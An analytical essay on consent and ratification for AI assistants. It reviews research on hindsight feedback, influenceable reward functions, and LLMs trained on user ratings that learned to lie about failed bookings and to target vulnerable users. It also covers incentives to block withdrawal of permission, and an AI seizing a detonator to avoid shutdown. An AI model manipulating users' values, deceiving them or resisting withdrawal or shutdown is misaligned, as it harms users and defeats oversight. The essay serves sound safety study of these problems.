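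In the British PARAMEDIC2 trial, published in 2018, paramedics gave either adrenaline or a placebo to about 8,000 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Only 224 of them, fewer than 3%, were alive 30 days later to give an opinion, and some of those had severe brain damage. Relatives who speak for the dead are giving their own view or guessing at the patient's.

Approval among survivors can hide a lot of harm. For example, one emergency treatment might leave 90 of 100 patients alive, 81 of whom approve of it, while another leaves 60 of 100 alive, 54 of whom approve. Both treatments have a 90% approval rate, although 30 more people died after the second. If researchers discarded the data of everyone who never consented, those deaths would disappear from the trial's results. For this reason, some ethics committees let researchers keep the data of patients who die before anyone can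 ask for their consent.

A survey can miss people who are still alive. A year after the reorganization, the assistant might ask everyone at Ana's business whether they are happy with it. The survey would miss the two bakers who lost their jobs, because they would no longer be on the staff list.

### Defending a choice you never made

Someone who is well and willing to answer may still misremember what she wanted. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In some rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead.

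Participants missed about three quarters of these swaps. Many explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

People can also be led to defend moral opinions they did not express. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When asked to explain their views, 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. In a later experiment with faces, people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice tended to choose the face they had first rejected when they saw the pair again.

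These people were told what they had chosen, and they came up with the reasons themselves, without anyone persuading them. People who look back on an act may therefore talk themselves into approving of it without any pressure from whoever carried it out.

Ana would notice that her building was gone, but she might be less sure what she had said about it in February. If the assistant told her a year later that she had wanted to free up capital and had leaned towards selling, she might accept this and recall several good reasons for it. Her approval would then be weak evidence of what she wanted before the sale. The experiments are only loosely comparable, since glancing at a photograph leaves a much weaker memory than running a bakery for years. They are still a good reason to keep her original words and show them to her before asking whether she approves.

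### Training a shopping assistant on hindsight

Patients and participants in these studies judged what other people had done. People's judgments of an AI system can also be used to train it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually compare responses right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when evaluators learn the outcome before judging.

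They argue that an immediate rating of advice contains a forecast. Let U(outcome; θ) be how good an outcome is for a person with preferences θ. Then

foresight value = the average of U(outcome; θ) over the outcomes she expects after the conversation,

hindsight value = the average of U(outcome; θ) over the outcomes that a separate simulation produces from her decision.

The assistant can increase the first by raising her hopes, but to increase the second it has to help her choose something that turns out well. The simulation may be inaccurate, and may even be produced by the assistant's own model. But if the simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, the assistant gains nothing by making the conversation more optimistic.

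The main experiment is set in an imaginary online shop with ten types of product. The customer sees three options and has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and usually wants the cheapest option that meets it. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The customer's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product she buys fails her requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the first gives her a utility of 1 and the second about 0.77.

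The chatbots were two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two shops had given better service. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons per task. With immediate feedback, the judge received only the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it was also told whether the purchase met the requirement, and with *oracle hindsight* it had full information about the options.

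Training on immediate feedback made the chatbots more popular but less useful. After one common form of this training, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. One chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product list did not specify its resolution. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

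They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in the United States, 100 per version. Participants asked about features or prices, received answers the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

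| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Immediately after the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a developer could not have predicted from those ratings that one would lead to nearly three times as much regret. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and how well the purchase turned out.

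This is good evidence that ratification can catch failures that immediate approval misses. But the conditions were ideal for hindsight. The task took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the experimenters told each buyer the truth about the product straight away. A year after the sale of her premises, Ana would have to discover the outcome herself, partly from accounts that the assistant keeps.

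Partial hindsight also allowed a failure that was harder to notice. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and it met her requirement, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain. But her utility was about 0.81, and it could have been 1. People can regret a bad purchase only if they find out that it was bad, and Ana would be in the same position if she never heard about a higher offer for her building.

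How much she learns also depends on how long she waits. In the mathematical part of *RLHS*, a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. After N steps, at most γ^(N+1) of the total possible value still lies ahead. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, up to 86% of the value is still to come after two weeks, and at most about 2.5% after a year. If γ is 0.999, up to 69% is still to come after a year. A shopper learns almost everything important about a television's resolution when she switches it on, but selling a family business can have consequences for decades.

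A small study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has started to measure such second thoughts in everyday life. Eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots, then asked again when they opened an email that seemed related, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations that were rated both times and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, and one of them replied that it had been repealed.

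Of the five reported measures, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and with eight participants this could be due to chance. Most of the conversations were about homework. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more critical, and they may also have affected others this way. The participants' explanations are more informative than the numbers. Participants said they revised their ratings mainly because they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere, and seldom just because time had passed.

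### When the assistant changes what she values

Liang and colleagues treat the customer's preferences as fixed by using the same θ in both formulas, and in the human study they told each participant what to look for. Hindsight corrects the customer's forecast of what will happen, but she still judges the result by whatever preferences she has when she rates it. If the assistant has changed those preferences, her rating will reflect the change.

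Suppose Ana gains money worth 60 to her by selling the premises, but loses work that was worth 80 to her in March. By her March values, the sale is worth −20. The assistant could get her approval in two ways.

| What the assistant does before the sale | What she expects | Her judgment a year later | Judged by her values in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the price, so that she expects 110 | 110 − 80 = +30 | 60 − 80 = −20 | −20 |
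| Halves how much she cares about the work | 60 − 40 = +20 | 60 − 40 = +20 | −20 |

Feedback after the outcome penalizes the exaggeration but rewards the change in Ana's values. A more accurate simulation would not help, because Ana already knows exactly what happened in the second case. Her values in March are not an infallible standard either. She might have tired of the bakery on her own, and her rating cannot show whether she would have.

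### What Claude's users approved of

The largest study of this problem in real conversations comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might come to believe in a plot against her, let Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person, or send a breakup message that Claude wrote word for word.

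A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could have this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

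The researchers called the effect *actualized* when the transcript contained signs that it had happened. They detected actualized cases for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270), but none for value judgments.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this was consistent across topics.

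In the actualized cases, approval was well below average where value judgments or actions had become distorted, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Many users with false beliefs had acted on them by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships, and most still held the beliefs. Anthropic's summary is therefore too simple in attributing the low ratings to users who had acted on what Claude told them.

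Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers defined their categories. They told the classifier to count a value judgment as actually distorted only if the user had adopted it from Claude *and* later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal, so the low approval for this group is unsurprising. The evidence for distorted actions also often included regret, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. For false beliefs, by contrast, a user could qualify by announcing her new conviction, and someone who thanks Claude for showing her the truth is likely to click thumbs-up.

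The same instructions leave out the case that matters most for ratification, in which Claude changes a user's values so thoroughly that she is pleased with the result. If a user feels clarity or relief about a new moral view and says "I've decided", the classifier should treat this as a sign of legitimate development. This is sensible for a study that has only transcripts, because people do learn from conversations, but it makes the two kinds of user look exactly alike. The study therefore cannot measure how often such changes happen, and the absence of detected cases is no evidence that they are rare.

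Thumbs ratings are also an unrepresentative sample, because few people click the buttons unless a conversation was notably good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. A user who regretted a message the next day would be counted only if she returned to the same conversation and said so. Most thumbs ratings are probably closer to Liang and colleagues' first rating than to their second.

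People sometimes rate a conversation with disempowerment potential highly because they want clear advice, not because they enjoy losing control. In a synthetic conversation that Sharma and colleagues wrote for another experiment, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked the AI to decide what to do next. Two replies both recommended food first and work afterwards, but one was direct and the other handed the decision back. A preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and can supply the reward in training, scored the direct reply at 0.838 and the other at −0.139. The researchers' grader classified the direct reply as supporting disempowerment, but many people in the user's position would consider it good help.

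That experiment used 360 such prompts to test what kind of replies the preference model rewards. The researchers generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected replies that the model scored highly. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The model's scores favored these replies less than the thumbs ratings might suggest, but did not reliably penalize them.

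### Why some mistakes survive hindsight

Hindsight worked in the television experiment because the buyer learned a plain fact and still wanted what she had wanted before. Claude users who regretted sending messages it had written were in a similar position. They soon saw the result, often a rejection or a blocked number, and could still recognize that the words were not theirs. When they said "It wasn't me," they were judging the messages by a standard that the conversation with Claude had not changed.

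Users with false beliefs also had bad outcomes. Sharma and colleagues describe financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. But a false belief can change how someone interprets an outcome. A man who thinks his family is spying on him may take their anger at the accusation as confirmation, and so become more certain in hindsight.

So later approval exposes bad outcomes better than it exposes changed beliefs, especially when the outcome is quick, visible and hard to explain away. It is less clear how far this holds for changed values, because the disempowerment study could detect them only when people regretted them, and the preferences in *RLHS* never changed.

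Ana would soon notice if the new flour made bad bread, whatever the assistant had told her. But if the assistant had wrongly convinced her that her bakery was about to fail, she might still believe it after a year of living on the proceeds of the sale. The bakery closed when she sold it, so she would never see it succeed, and she would take every other closed shop on the street as proof that she had sold just in time.

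## What does an AI do when it is optimized for consent it can influence?

If Ana still believes after a year that she sold just in time, she will approve of the sale, and an assistant trained on her approval will be rewarded. Training would then reinforce whatever conversations gave her that belief. How strongly it does so depends on when she gives the approval used for training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model of a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

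### A person who changes while the AI plans

Researchers usually describe a planning AI with a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the AI receives a reward. The same fixed reward function applies at every step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the planning horizon.

Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. Each action can now change both the world and θ.

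Let v(θ, a) be the value that a person in state θ puts on action a. Ana might value selling the premises at −80 when she loves her work, but at +40 if she grew tired of baking. In each state, she also has opinions about what should happen when she is in the other, much as a sober person has opinions about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

The model does not specify which version of the person should judge the AI's policy. If no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the AI's designer has to choose.

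To say that the AI influenced Ana, we also need to know how she would have changed without it. The model uses the inaction policy, which always does nothing. Ana may tire of early mornings even if the assistant never speaks to her, so her cognitive state follows some path θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under inaction too. Carroll and colleagues call the probabilities of these paths her natural evolution. A policy π influences her if

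P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if and only if every optimal policy under it changes the person's natural evolution.

This definition does not refer to intentions. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that is rewarded only for behaving randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an incentive for influence, even though it does not mention people. The definition also covers welcome influence, such as a good reading tutor changing its pupil's cognitive states. An incentive for influence therefore shows which changes in people optimization will favour, but someone still has to judge whether those changes are bad.

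The baseline is also partly a matter of choice. In an example about a news feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Ana's assistant already orders the flour, so if it suddenly did nothing, her life would change too.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. If it does, Bob believes them at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing.

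Carroll and colleagues describe this example as mathematically identical to another one, about a personal trainer, which has the following values:

| | Shows him conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of three steps. He is natural at the first step and influenced from then on. His total score depends on which Bob judges each step:

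| Who judges each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Influencing him every time | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step (real-time reward) | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 | +30 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | +30 |

Under real-time reward, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points in the first step, but Bob's later enthusiasm more than makes up for the loss. With only two steps, it would leave him alone, because that would score 20 and influencing him would score 0. Over three steps, influencing him would still score higher if doing nothing were worth 0 instead of 10.

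Final reward gives the AI an incentive to influence Bob even when there is only a single step. Bob is already a believer by the time he gives his judgment, so his original objection isn't counted and he scores the step at +100, whereas doing nothing would have earned 10.

### The objectives as consent rules

Each of these three ways of scoring resembles a form of consent. Initial reward is like one-time consent, because the person's judgment at the start applies to everything that follows. Real-time reward is like revocable consent, because her present judgment always counts. Final reward is like ratification, because her later self judges what happened earlier.

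The comparison is an interpretation, because Carroll and colleagues write about rewards rather than permissions. Rewards come in degrees and can be added up, so influenced Bob's two scores of +100 outweigh natural Bob's −100. But if the system needed Bob's permission at every step, natural Bob would refuse at the first one and could never become the Bob who agrees.

Another advantage of permission is that a refusal can block the act without having to outweigh a competing score. Under real-time reward, if natural Bob really hated the idea, he could score it at −1,000 to protect himself. But Carroll and colleagues argue that influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever.

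Still, the comparison with rewards is useful because training usually turns people's yeses and noes into scores. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender system that learns from clicks close to real-time reward, because people click according to how they feel at the time. They consider standard RLHF closer to final reward, because people compare responses after reading them and may already have been swayed.

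They test eight objectives in all, on both Bob and Derek. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. He pursues poetry only if his AI assistant pushes him, and he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Nearest consent rule | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
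|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | One-time consent | Leaves him alone if he starts out natural | Pushes him into poetry |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Revocable consent | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ratification | Influences him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been at each moment without the AI | Hypothetical consent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
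| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter his natural evolution | Revocable consent with a ban on influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at this moment, with no planning beyond one step | Separate consent to each step | Leaves him alone unless he already believes | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom somebody picks | Consent of an idealized self | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
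| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Unanimous consent of all possible selves | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives that make the AI leave both men alone without someone first picking the right version of each, and they do so by having it do nothing.

### Why Ana's first answer is no refuge

Initial reward protected Bob, and it seems safe in general. Nothing the assistant does later can change the answer Ana gave in February. If the assistant only ever serves Ana as she was then, it seems to have no reason to influence her later selves.

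If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, optimizing his initial reward favours keeping him that way. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to influence him to believe them again, whatever he now says. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Developers could periodically ask Bob for his preferences again, but he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him a believer.

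An AI can also keep someone's preferences fixed by preventing him from finding out what else he might like. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking video game in which a human player and a robot make onion soup together. At the start, the player only likes carrying plates, but he comes to prefer whichever task he has just done. If he carried an onion across the kitchen, he would begin to enjoy that too and carry fewer plates. A robot that serves his initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block his way to the onions, even when one onion would improve the team's score. Under real-time reward, the robot has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy, and the robot can block the plates until he gives in and learns to like carrying onions.

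If Ana first authorized her assistant to expand her bakery, it could keep her from learning that she prefers a small one. A quiet month might teach her this, so an assistant optimized for her first instruction has reason to keep her diary full.

Derek's case is stranger, because satisfying his initial preferences destroys them. The young Derek wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one, and from then on he values each step of his life at −10. The objective doesn't count the later Derek's evaluations, so there is no limit to how unhappy he could be. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, which the old Charlie would have given a perfect score of 0, but the new, anxious Charlie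 scores at −5.

One-time consent has the same weakness if an AI treats it as a goal to achieve. In ordinary life, consent mostly works as permission, so a surgeon whose patient has agreed to an operation is not obliged to perform it if she later objects. But an AI that scores itself by her first answer has a reason to go ahead despite her objections.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is the strictest of the eight objectives. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with *unambiguous desirability*. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach under some policy of the AI,

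expected total of v(θ, a) under the policy ≥ expected total of v(θ, a) under inaction.

Every version of Ana must therefore consider having the assistant at least as good as having none. Inaction always passes, because it is the same as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of Ana without making things worse for another.

The rule allows only inaction in Bob's case. Each time the system shows him conspiracy theories, natural Bob loses 110 points compared with being left alone, and no gain to influenced Bob can make up for it. This is the right answer for Bob, but the same veto blocks useful acts. Influenced Bob has a veto even if the system never influences anyone, because it could. If natural Bob would like to see corrections of popular myths and influenced Bob would loathe them, the system is not allowed to show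 them. A more persuasive AI could produce more versions of a person, each with a veto, so the rule may allow an assistant to do less for Ana the more power it has over her.

Unanimity does not always prevent unwelcome influence either. In Charlie's case, ParetoUD recommends making him anxious. The original Charlie and every more anxious version of him would rather drink two units of water than one, so none objects to the extra water. But these preferences don't cover whether it is good to make the calm Charlie anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about which preferences to have, and they mark this result as hard to assess.

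Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana. Yet her case has the same evaluations and the same pattern of change as Bob's, so any formula based only on those must treat the two cases alike.

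A consent record also could not show whether Bob or Diana had benefited, because each would refuse beforehand and approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description of each case might distinguish them, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. A rule for consent would at least require information about how each person came to consent.

### Can developers fix this by shortening the AI's plans?

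Under real-time reward, influencing Bob becomes advantageous at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 1. It assumes that a person has two possible cognitive states, that the AI can move her from the original state to the other with one particular action, and that she can never go back. Bob does not meet this last condition, since he recovers as soon as the system stops influencing him.

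Let r₀ be the highest average real-time reward per step that the AI can earn over an unlimited future if it never influences her. Let r₁ be the average that some policy could earn after influencing her. The theorem says that if

r₁ − r₀ > ε

for some positive number ε, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence whenever the planning horizon H is long enough. Influencing her has a one-off cost K, in points lost along the way. Afterwards the AI gains about r₁ − r₀ at every step, so influence pays once H × (r₁ − r₀) is greater than K.

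Suppose Ana's satisfaction with her assistant averages 6 points a week while she cares about the bakery. It would average 8 if she cared less, because she would notice fewer mistakes. Getting her to care less would take many awkward conversations that lose the assistant 50 points in total, which the extra 2 points a week would make up in 25 weeks. It is easy for an assistant to gain from this kind of influence, because people with lower standards are easier to please and even a tiny lasting gain eventually outweighs the initial loss.

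Developers might therefore give the assistant a short planning horizon. This helps prevent influence that takes a long time to carry out or to produce results. An assistant that plans one day ahead has no incentive to spend half a year weakening Ana's attachment to her work.

But some influence increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news feed that can show clickbait, which gets more clicks today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, whereas one that plans further ahead avoids it because of the later loss. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Final reward can also create an incentive to influence people within a single step, as Bob's example showed.

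Lengthening the horizon thus removes some incentives and creates others, and Carroll and colleagues find no length that is safe in general. With a one-day horizon, Ana's assistant would not try to change her ambitions, but it would still gain by asking her to sign when she is exhausted. It would also be worse at its job, since many useful plans for a bakery take months.

### What models learned from users' ratings

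The model describes optimal policies, which a trained AI may never find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training produces in practice. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

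Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and rated supportive replies highly, so the model learned to encourage them.

In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who gives up the trip never discovers that the booking failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the model stopped lying and discouraged users from taking the trip instead.

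A third setting comes closest to ratification. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead, so the model was rewarded for approval that its own advice had produced. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always feels good in the short term.

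Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful support, and gave them background descriptions that suggested dependence on the chatbot. Most worryingly, the model learned to recognize these users and gave harmful support only to them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, because they rated that highly. The effect did not depend on describing the gameable users as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, so a developer who relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

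All the users were simulated, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Their results support the prediction that systems will influence whoever rates them, but are little evidence about influence that builds up over months. The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so larger models do not seem to be immune. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others in which real people gave mistaken approval to a model that training had made more convincing.

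### When consent is only a limit

The experiments rewarded approval itself. When consent is only a constraint, the assistant still gains from what Ana's approval makes possible.

Suppose its objective values a sale of the premises at 100 points and keeping them at 40. If Ana approves with probability p, the expected score is

100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p.

The assistant earns 6 points for each ten percentage points it adds to p, whether it does so by presenting honest figures more clearly or by describing the roof as worse than it is.

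The constraint would have stopped the system from influencing Bob because the influence was itself the act he refused. Ana's assistant, however, needs permission to sell the building but not to tell her over breakfast that she looks tired. It could change her answer about the sale with enough such remarks, without breaking a rule.

With revocable consent, the incentive to prevent withdrawal can be large. Suppose a permission earns the assistant 10 points a day, and each day Ana has a probability q of withdrawing it at closing time. The permission lasts 1/q days on average, so its expected value is 10/q points. If the assistant can lower q from 2% to 1%, that value doubles from 500 points to 1,000.

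The assistant would even accept being less useful to keep Ana from withdrawing. If doing so reduced its useful work by 4 points a day, it would still expect 6 × 100 = 600 points, more than the 500 it started with. An optimizer could therefore put much of its effort into becoming hard to leave. It might keep the accounts in a form that only it can read, or let Ana's contact with the old mill lapse so that she has nothing to go back to. Like the booking model, it could also steer her away from situations where she would notice a failure.

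Research on AI companions suggests why it can be misleading when users don't withdraw consent. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents work at the UK's AI Security Institute in which people sought an AI's company more over time but enjoyed it less. If Ana became attached to her assistant in this way, she would keep renewing its permissions even though it was doing her less and less good. A system that counted her renewals as endorsement would mistake her attachment for approval.

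The assistant can also raise its chances without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Ana owns the bakery with her brother, and either of them may approve a new oven. Their chances of saying yes depend on the time of day:

| | In the morning | Late in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 50% |
| Her brother | 40% | 80% |

If the assistant chose whom to ask and when at random, it would get approval half the time. By always asking the brother in the evening, it gets approval four times out of five without pressuring either owner. Across millions of users, choosing whom to ask becomes the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, in which most people never see the behaviour that would alarm them.

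The assistant may score higher on its objective by not asking at all. If it already has a permission and there is a 30% chance that Ana would cancel it when reminded, reminding her can only lower its score.

How far a real assistant would go depends on whether its training or planning connects early conversations to the later sale. If developers score each conversation separately and give those from months earlier no credit for the sale, nothing directly rewards the slow approach. But an assistant with the explicit goal of reorganizing a bakery over a year would have to connect its early actions to later results to do the job well. Better planning would help it schedule the deliveries and also work out when Ana is most likely to agree.

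### Training on later judgments

Several researchers have recently proposed that developers stop training models on what pleases people in the moment. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that immediate ratings miss effects that build up through repeated use, such as fading skills and emotional dependence. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. This mode would learn from outcomes that appear days, weeks or longer after a conversation, such as less regret, more accurate beliefs and steady progress towards a person's goals.

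Their criticism of immediate ratings is well founded. Besides the experiments with simulated users, Anderson and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of model updates that were too flattering. Later judgments should also correct some mistakes, as they did for the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

In Carroll and colleagues' terms, though, using a later judgment moves the objective towards final reward, which gave the system the strongest incentive to influence Bob. An assistant rewarded for low regret would also be rewarded for reconciling Ana to a poor decision.

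Progress towards goals has a similar weakness. Suppose Ana wanted to open a second shop within two years and is a fifth of the way there. If the assistant persuades her that she really wanted free weekends, she may report that she has nearly reached her goal. Researchers could prevent this by measuring progress against the goals she wrote down at the start, but that measure is close to initial reward. An assistant optimized for it would score higher by discouraging her from giving up the second shop, even if she had good reasons to.

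Some of the proposed outcomes are harder to influence through conversation. The accuracy of Ana's beliefs about her rent depends on the actual rent, and an assistant can't reduce her overdraft just by talking to her. These measures would be good evidence against an assistant that had misled her. But selling the premises would also clear the overdraft, so a system optimized to reduce the overdraft would still push for the sale. As with privileged reward, whoever picks the outcomes also decides what matters in her life, and the objective is then no longer based on her consent.

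Denton and colleagues list effects that make later judgments even less reliable, including loss of trust in one's own judgment and unconscious adoption of an AI's traits or beliefs. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise, and observe that people need this expertise to supervise the AI. A specialist who has lost some of her skill may praise the AI sincerely but is less able to judge whether it served her well, and waiting a year to ask her would make her judgment worse.

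There is also a practical obstacle, which Anderson and colleagues call the credit-assignment problem. If Ana regrets the sale after a year, it is hard to tell which of several hundred conversations contributed to it. The system learns little from feedback this rare and noisy, so it tends to learn from more plentiful signals instead. Developers would probably train another model to predict Ana's regret and reward the assistant for a low prediction. The assistant would then have an incentive to produce conversations that the model predicts people won't regret, even if they do.

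This obstacle also offers some protection for now, because a signal too weak to teach an assistant how to improve Ana's life is also too weak to teach it how to reshape her values over a year. The instability that Williams and colleagues found at ten steps is consistent with this. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long horizons improves. The methods that would make later judgments useful for training would also give an assistant an incentive to influence those judgments.

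Anderson and colleagues include safeguards for users' autonomy. People would choose whether the system acts as a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks with them or a *coach* that challenges them. The system would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it. This improves on hidden influence, because someone who picks a coach has agreed to pressure of a kind she can recognize. But her choice doesn't settle which changes in herself she has agreed to. If Ana turned on the coach in March, she could turn it off in June, but three months of coaching could have influenced that decision.

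## Can withdrawal and ratification be protected from the AI's influence?

Ana's right to turn off the coach gives her little protection if the coaching determines whether she uses that right. Some proposed protections change what an AI gains from a person's answer, so that it has no incentive to influence her. Others score the AI by an answer it could not have influenced. Institutions can also do some of the asking instead of the AI.

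### Compensating the assistant for a lost permission

An AI has a reason to prevent withdrawal if it scores less after losing a permission. Utility indifference compensates the AI for the lost score. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. The threat may not work, because the AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore considers making the AI indifferent to the detonation, which would remove its motive to take control.

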